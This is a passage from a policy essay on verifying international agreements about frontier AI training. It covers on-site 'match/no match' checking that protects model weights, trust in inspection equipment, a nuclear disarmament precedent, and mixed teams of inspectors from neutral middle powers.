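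The developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will draw on the AI institutes' network for a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which is one of the methods in the RAND paper. They will also study a new mechanism for international cooperation (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

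A repository would let a government without an institute read results that it can't get today, but the government couldn't check those results without access to the models. American developers have now promised independent experts that access. The US government, which interrupted foreign access twice in 2026, has made no such promise.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues against this approach in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the US could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable. Governments could do both, and the EU can already demand to evaluate models on its market. But the EU can't use its laws to find out what is being trained in China, so enforcement alone would not reassure an American government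 that feared falling behind.

### Secrets that inspectors could take away

An inspector inside a frontier data centre could learn how a company connects its chips, what data it uses and how it adjusts the training. In the worst case, inspection equipment could copy the model's weights. A developer would resist inspection even if its government had signed an agreement, and the government might side with the developer.

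The main technical reply is to do the checking at the developer's site, so that secrets don't have to leave it. Computers in a sealed room with no outside connection would repeat parts of a training run and report only "match" or "no match". A model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains 8 trillion bits. Three hundred yes-or-no answers contain at most 300 bits, about as much as a 37-character message, so nobody could smuggle out the weights that way.

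The limit protects ideas less well, because even a short message can pass on a useful training setting. It also doesn't stop human inspectors from remembering what they see. Hosts can cover sensitive equipment and restrict where visitors go, but each restriction gives a cheating host somewhere to hide things.

Both sides would also have to trust the checking equipment. If the developer builds it, the inspectors may suspect that it always reports a match, and if the inspectors build it, the developer may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter. The two sides could build a large batch together, let each side dismantle some randomly chosen devices, and install the rest. A network tap is easier to check this way than a leading AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, so simple devices have an advantage even if they reveal less.

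Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. From 2007 they studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead without learning how it was built. They developed a prototype that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only whether the reading meets an agreed standard. The project showed that a non-nuclear state can help design the equipment rather than just accept the result. But no disarmament treaty has yet used the device, and checking a training run is harder than checking a warhead in a container.

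### The case for neutral verifiers

If American and Chinese inspectors can't enter each other's data centres, inspectors from a third country might be allowed in. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties for verifying agreements. A country without a frontier developer has less to gain from stolen training methods than a rival does, and its findings might convince governments that trust neither the United States nor China. The foundation and another funder are offering about $10 million for work on what middle powers can do about advanced AI.

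A middle power would weaken this case if it joined a project to build a frontier model, because it would then have a use for the secrets. Middle powers may have to choose between competing with the leading developers and inspecting them, or at least have different countries do each.

Middle powers would struggle to staff joint monitoring because few have engineers who know how a cluster of 100,000 chips works, and companies could hire away the ones they train. But verifying a run takes narrower skills than building a model. Inspectors need to read serial numbers, maintain taps and operate a standard program for repeating calculations. The test-ban organisation has trained staff from much poorer countries to analyse seismic data, and a similar programme could prepare inspectors before any treaty existed. Spotting new ways to cheat would still take experts like those at frontier companies.

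Dependence on one side is harder to fix. Britain has the most experienced evaluators, but it is a close intelligence partner of the United States and needs American permission to test the best models. China would have good reason to doubt Britain's neutrality, as well as Australia's and Canada's. Singapore has better relations with both powers and ran many of the AI institutes' joint tests, yet the new American licensing rule treats it as a place where chips might reach Chinese companies. Kenya has fewer ties to either side's AI industry but no documented capacity to run large tests.

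The United States and China are unlikely to both accept inspectors from any single country, so an agreement could use mixed teams. Each side would name some inspectors from third countries and could reject a few of the other's choices. Every inspector would see the same readings, and the team would have to publish any disagreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as an early step, which would also let both sides get to know potential inspectors. A mixed team would reach findings more slowly than a single agency, so the agreement would need a rule for pausing a suspicious training run while the inspectors debated it.
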